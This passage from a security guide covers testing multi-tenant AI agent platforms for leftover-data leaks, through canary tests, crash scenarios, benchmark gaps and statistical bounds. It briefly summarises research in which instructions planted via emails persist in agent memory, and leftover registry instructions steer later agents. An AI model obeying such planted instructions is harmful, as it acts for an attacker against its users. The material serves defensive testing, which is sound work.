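1. Start the agent from a fixed image, with no tenant data and no real credentials. Load only the programs and public data that every session needs.
2. Take the shared snapshot.
3. Restore a copy for A's session. Before the first request, give every random-number generator a new seed, replace any saved IDs and reopen network connections.
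4. Add A's files and short-lived credentials.
5. Destroy the copy when the session ends. Never save it over the shared snapshot.
6. If A needs to resume later, save a separate snapshot that belongs only to A. Encrypt it with a key that only A's sessions can use, and set an expiry date.

Some platforms provide hooks that help with step 3. For example, AWS's *Implement code before or after Lambda function snapshots* describes one hook that runs before a snapshot and another that runs after a restore. The first can close connections and remove temporary data, but freed memory may stay in the snapshot, so it's safer not to load private data before step 2.

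*Tracekit Box* goes further than step 4 for credentials. It never puts the real password or token in the virtual machine and gives the agent only a placeholder. When the agent contacts an approved service, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real value. The proxy also removes the real value from replies that it can read. A snapshot of the machine then contains no working credential, but it still contains A's customer table.

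The separate key in step 6 lets the operator make every copy of A's snapshot unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups, by destroying that key. The operator still needs to check who is asking before each restore, because if the system decrypts A's snapshot for a request from B, B gets everything in it.

Restoring an old snapshot can also undo a deletion. If A's agent saved a token on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday, restoring Monday's snapshot brings it back. *Safe to Resume?* notes that a restore doesn't cover anything outside the sandbox, such as accounts with other services, so the token still works unless A has revoked it or it has expired.

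## How can an operator test whether one tenant can read another's leftovers?

An operator can plant canaries, which are unique markers, in one test tenant's session and search for them from another's. Finding even one proves that the system leaks, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Even after 300 clean trials, the true rate could be about one leak in every 100 handovers from one tenant's session to the next on the same equipment.

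### The canary test

The operator needs two test accounts, A and B, and a cluster with the same images, runtime and storage settings as production. One trial goes as follows:

1. Make a different canary for each place where A can write, so that a match identifies the route. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, generates one kind of canary as 64 random hexadecimal digits. That is long enough to rule out a chance match. Keep the list of canaries outside the systems under test.
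2. Plant the canaries from inside A's session and read each one back. If A can't read a canary, the planting failed, and that part of the trial doesn't count.
3. End A's session.
4. Start B's session on the same node and with the same storage class. Record the node, the pod's unique ID and the volumes. If the platform reuses workers, limit it to one worker so that B is sure to get A's.
5. Search everything that B can read, using only B's permissions. Search again a few minutes later.
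6. Search the node's disk, the storage system, the central logs and any snapshots with operator access.

| Place | How A plants a canary | How B looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writes one each to /tmp, /dev/shm, the workspace and a hidden file | Searches every readable file |
| Processes | Keeps one in a Python variable and serves another from a small web server | Lists variables and processes, and connects to every open local port |
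| Browser | Saves one in a cookie for a test website | Opens the same website and reads its cookies |
| Package cache | Installs a dummy package that contains one | Searches the cache |
| Model server | Puts one in a conversation and saves it | Tries to restore the saved conversation |
| Agent memory | Asks the agent to remember one | Requests the record by its ID and searches for its topic |
| Logs | Prints one | Opens every log that customers can view |

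If every canary starts with the word "canary-", B can search files for the format without having the list:

```
grep -raoE 'canary-[0-9a-f]{64}' /tmp /workspace /dev/shm /home
```

This command includes hidden files but misses canaries in compressed or encoded data, so the operator should also unpack archives and search for the canaries in common encodings.

If B finds a canary, the system has leaked. If only the operator finds it, the canary is leftover state that B couldn't reach in that trial. This happened in NVIDIA's marker test, where a secret remained on a volume that no other tenant had received. The operator should still fix such cases, because a later mistake could give B access.

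The operator also needs to check that the search works. In one trial, the operator can deliberately mount A's old volume in B's pod. If the search doesn't find the canary there, its clean results in other trials aren't evidence that the tenants are isolated.

### What a simple search can miss

Asking B's agent whether it can see anyone else's data is unreliable, because the agent may miss data or answer wrongly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tests coding agents in containers, instead inspects the container's processes, files and saved sessions directly. It counts an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent attempted it. Similarly, a leak test needs to confirm that the search finished before reporting no leak, because a script that crashes halfway can miss canaries that are present.

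The operator has to test every route to the same data. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) used canaries to test MemClaw, a commercial memory service for agents. They divided 24 agents from a single tenant into four groups and checked whether agents could read records outside their permissions.

Searching by topic returned a record in 72 of 164 attempts that should have failed. It also missed 4 of 28 records that the agent was allowed to see, so this kind of search can miss real leaks. Requesting a record by its ID exposed a different fault, which let an agent with restricted access read another group's record because the code checked only the agent's tenant.

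The service's operator fixed the second fault the next day. In a new test, Margalit and colleagues found that all 36 forbidden requests failed and all 36 permitted ones succeeded. The permitted requests matter because the forbidden ones would also have failed if the service had been offline. Separation between tenants held throughout.

Some leftovers change B's results without containing any text from A. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes preferences that stay in a registry shared by several agents. Ordinary logs record only a successful tool call, while the next agent's analysis comes out wrong. In all ten runs with a small model, leftover preferences and instructions still affected the model after ten turns, but false facts never did. The operator can test for this by setting an unusual preference as A, such as writing dates backwards, and checking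 whether B's agent follows it.

Unfinished work from A's session can also cause a leak after B's session has started. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for training agents that operate desktop programs, stops background work, pending input and unfinished saves before it reuses a desktop. It also checks that delayed requests from the old session can't reach the new one. An operator can test for this kind of leak by ending A's session during a slow save and repeating the search after a few minutes, in case the save finishes late. The operator should also test whether A can get B's data, by having A leave behind a script that copies new files to an outside server, having B write a canary, and checking whether the canary reaches that server.

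### Repeating the test for each ending

A pod can end in ways that skip its cleanup hooks, so a clean result after a normal close doesn't cover a crash. The operator should repeat the test for each ending:

| Ending | How to cause it | What to check in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Normal close | Use the product's own logout or "end session" function | Whether the pod and its volumes are gone |
| Crash | Make the agent's main process exit with an error | Whether B gets the restarted container |
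| Out-of-memory kill | Load data until the container exceeds its limit | The same, and any half-written files |
| Forced deletion | Delete the pod with `--force` and a grace period of zero | Whether A's processes are still running when B starts |
| Node restart | Reboot the machine during A's session | Files on the node's disk once it is back |

Heavy load can change the result of every row, because cleanup takes longer and replacement sandboxes may run out. The operator should repeat the tests for all five endings while many other sessions start and stop and the disks are busy.

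How a session ends can affect whether data remains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, ran a small experiment on a chat application that deletes a user's files after each session. When they crashed the application during deletion, files remained in 3 of 30 runs. The application also sends its server a single request to delete the server's copy, and when the network failed, data remained in 4 of 30 attempts.

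The application ran on personal computers, so these rates don't carry over to Kubernetes. They are also imprecise, because three failures in thirty runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. But both faults could occur on an agent platform, where a crash can interrupt a wipe and a lost message can prevent one from starting.

### Why do agent security benchmarks miss these leaks?

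Most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks so that one task can't affect the score of the next. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that stores user A's grocery budget and mentions it to user B in a later session. If a benchmark clears the assistant's memory before B's session, the assistant passes even if it would reveal the budget every time in normal use.

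*CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that run code, restores the environment's state after each test case and fully resets it after every 30. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but a leak test has to examine the operator's own cleanup, which the benchmark's reset replaces.

The benchmark in *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) clears the chat history between sessions but keeps the agent's memory file and scheduled tasks. It plants a malicious instruction through something the agent reads, such as an email, and then runs five more sessions. Across five models, the planted instructions kept taking effect with no measurable decline.

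All those sessions belong to one user, so the benchmark doesn't measure leaks between tenants. Its scoring method would still suit such a test. Xu and colleagues record separately whether the instruction reached the agent's storage and whether it later had an effect, so a failure to plant the instruction isn't mistaken for a successful defence.

Siu and colleagues recommend tests that span several sessions. To test for leftover state, a benchmark also has to change the user between sessions and leave all cleanup to the platform.

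### Watching for leaks in production

A test before launch can't cover every condition that occurs later. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang and colleagues propose three signals that an operator could monitor for leftover context:

- Canary tokens: the operator keeps planting canaries in production and scans other tenants' outputs for them.
- Context reset latency: the operator measures the time from the end of a session until the system has completely cleared its temporary data.
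- Node affinity: the operator tracks how often sessions move between workers, since each move is another chance to inherit an earlier session's data.

Zhang and colleagues propose these signals in a position paper and give no figures for how many leaks the signals would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. The related MemClaw test used canaries, but only in planned trials within one tenant, and it didn't test the other two signals.

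Scanning outputs can miss leaks, because B's agent can receive A's data without repeating it. In the llama.cpp trials described earlier, a scan of the model's replies would have missed 74 of the 200 leaks. Canaries in production should come from the operator's own test accounts, so that no customer's agent has strange text planted in its context.

The reset time is useful only when compared with the time until the next handover. If clearing takes four seconds and B arrives after two, B may find A's data. The average reset time can be short even when some resets finish too late, so the operator should look at the slowest cases and include sessions that never finished clearing. A cleanup script's report of success isn't enough to show that clearing has finished.

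An operator can learn little from movement between workers on a platform with single-use sandboxes, where every session gets a new pod. The operator can instead record which tenant uses each pod and volume, by unique ID, and raise an alarm if a second tenant uses the same one. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar check for caches, which flags any request that receives another tenant's entry. These checks cover every recorded use instead of a sample, but they depend on correct tenant IDs.

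### What do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose each handover leaks with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict another. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

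p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value is called the 95% upper bound. For 300 trials it is about 1%.

| Trials with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this would allow in a million handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit. The true number could be zero, but the test alone can't rule out a number as high as that limit.

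Published tests are often near the top of this table. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a document retrieval test with 300 cross-tenant attempts per configuration. In another part of the MemClaw test, agents outside a group saw none of that group's canaries in 80 attempts. Margalit and colleagues give an upper bound of 4.6% for this result, slightly above the table's figure because they calculated a two-sided interval.

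Dividing the trials among conditions weakens the result further. If an operator spreads 300 trials equally over six conditions, each condition gets only 50, and its upper bound is about 6%. Reporting only the combined figure of 1% would hide how little the operator knows about individual conditions, such as crashes.

#### Why are rare faults harder to rule out?

The calculation fails if the trials share a cause that affects their results. Suppose the operator runs 300 trials in ten batches of 30, and a leak depends on how busy the node is. All 30 trials in a batch run under nearly the same load, so they tend to leak together or not at all. In the extreme case, ten clean batches provide no more evidence than ten clean trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

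The trials may also miss the condition that causes the leak. Suppose a wipe runs out of time only during the busiest periods, which account for 1% of handovers, and every unfinished wipe exposes A's files. A million handovers would produce 10,000 leaks, but 300 trials on a quiet night would find none, and running more on quiet nights wouldn't help. The operator needs to run trials on many nodes at random times, including the busiest periods, and also create heavy load deliberately.

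Even an accurate average leak rate is a poor guide to what a malicious tenant can do. If an out-of-memory kill skips the wipe, an ordinary customer may trigger one once a year, but an attacker who wants to leave a script for the next tenant can trigger one in every session.

### Combining tests with an argument from design

Since no practical number of trials can rule out a rare leak, the operator also needs a reason why the leak can't happen. For files in a workspace, the argument might be:

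1. Every session gets a new pod, and the operator's code never assigns a used pod to another tenant.
2. Each pod gets a new volume, which no other pod can mount.
3. The storage provider never returns old data on a new volume.
4. The cluster rejects pods that mount directories from the node or writable volumes shared between tenants.

If all four statements are true, B can't find A's files in the new workspace, no matter how busy the node is or how A's session ended. The operator can test each statement directly, for example by trying to create a pod that violates the fourth.

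This argument covers only workspace files. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. An operator with excellent evidence about volumes but none about logs therefore can't claim that tenants are fully separated. The paper also asks testers to state their assumptions, including which events they tested, what their monitoring couldn't observe and why the results should apply outside the test environment.

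Conclusions drawn from a system's documented design can also be wrong. In MemClaw, a read succeeded even though the documented rules forbade it, and in NVIDIA's marker test the storage outlasted its claim, contrary to the current documentation. A handful of trials was enough to find each fault because neither depended on rare conditions. A software update can also make a correct conclusion about isolation outdated, so the operator should repeat the canary test whenever the agent's image, Kubernetes, the sandbox software or the storage driver changes.
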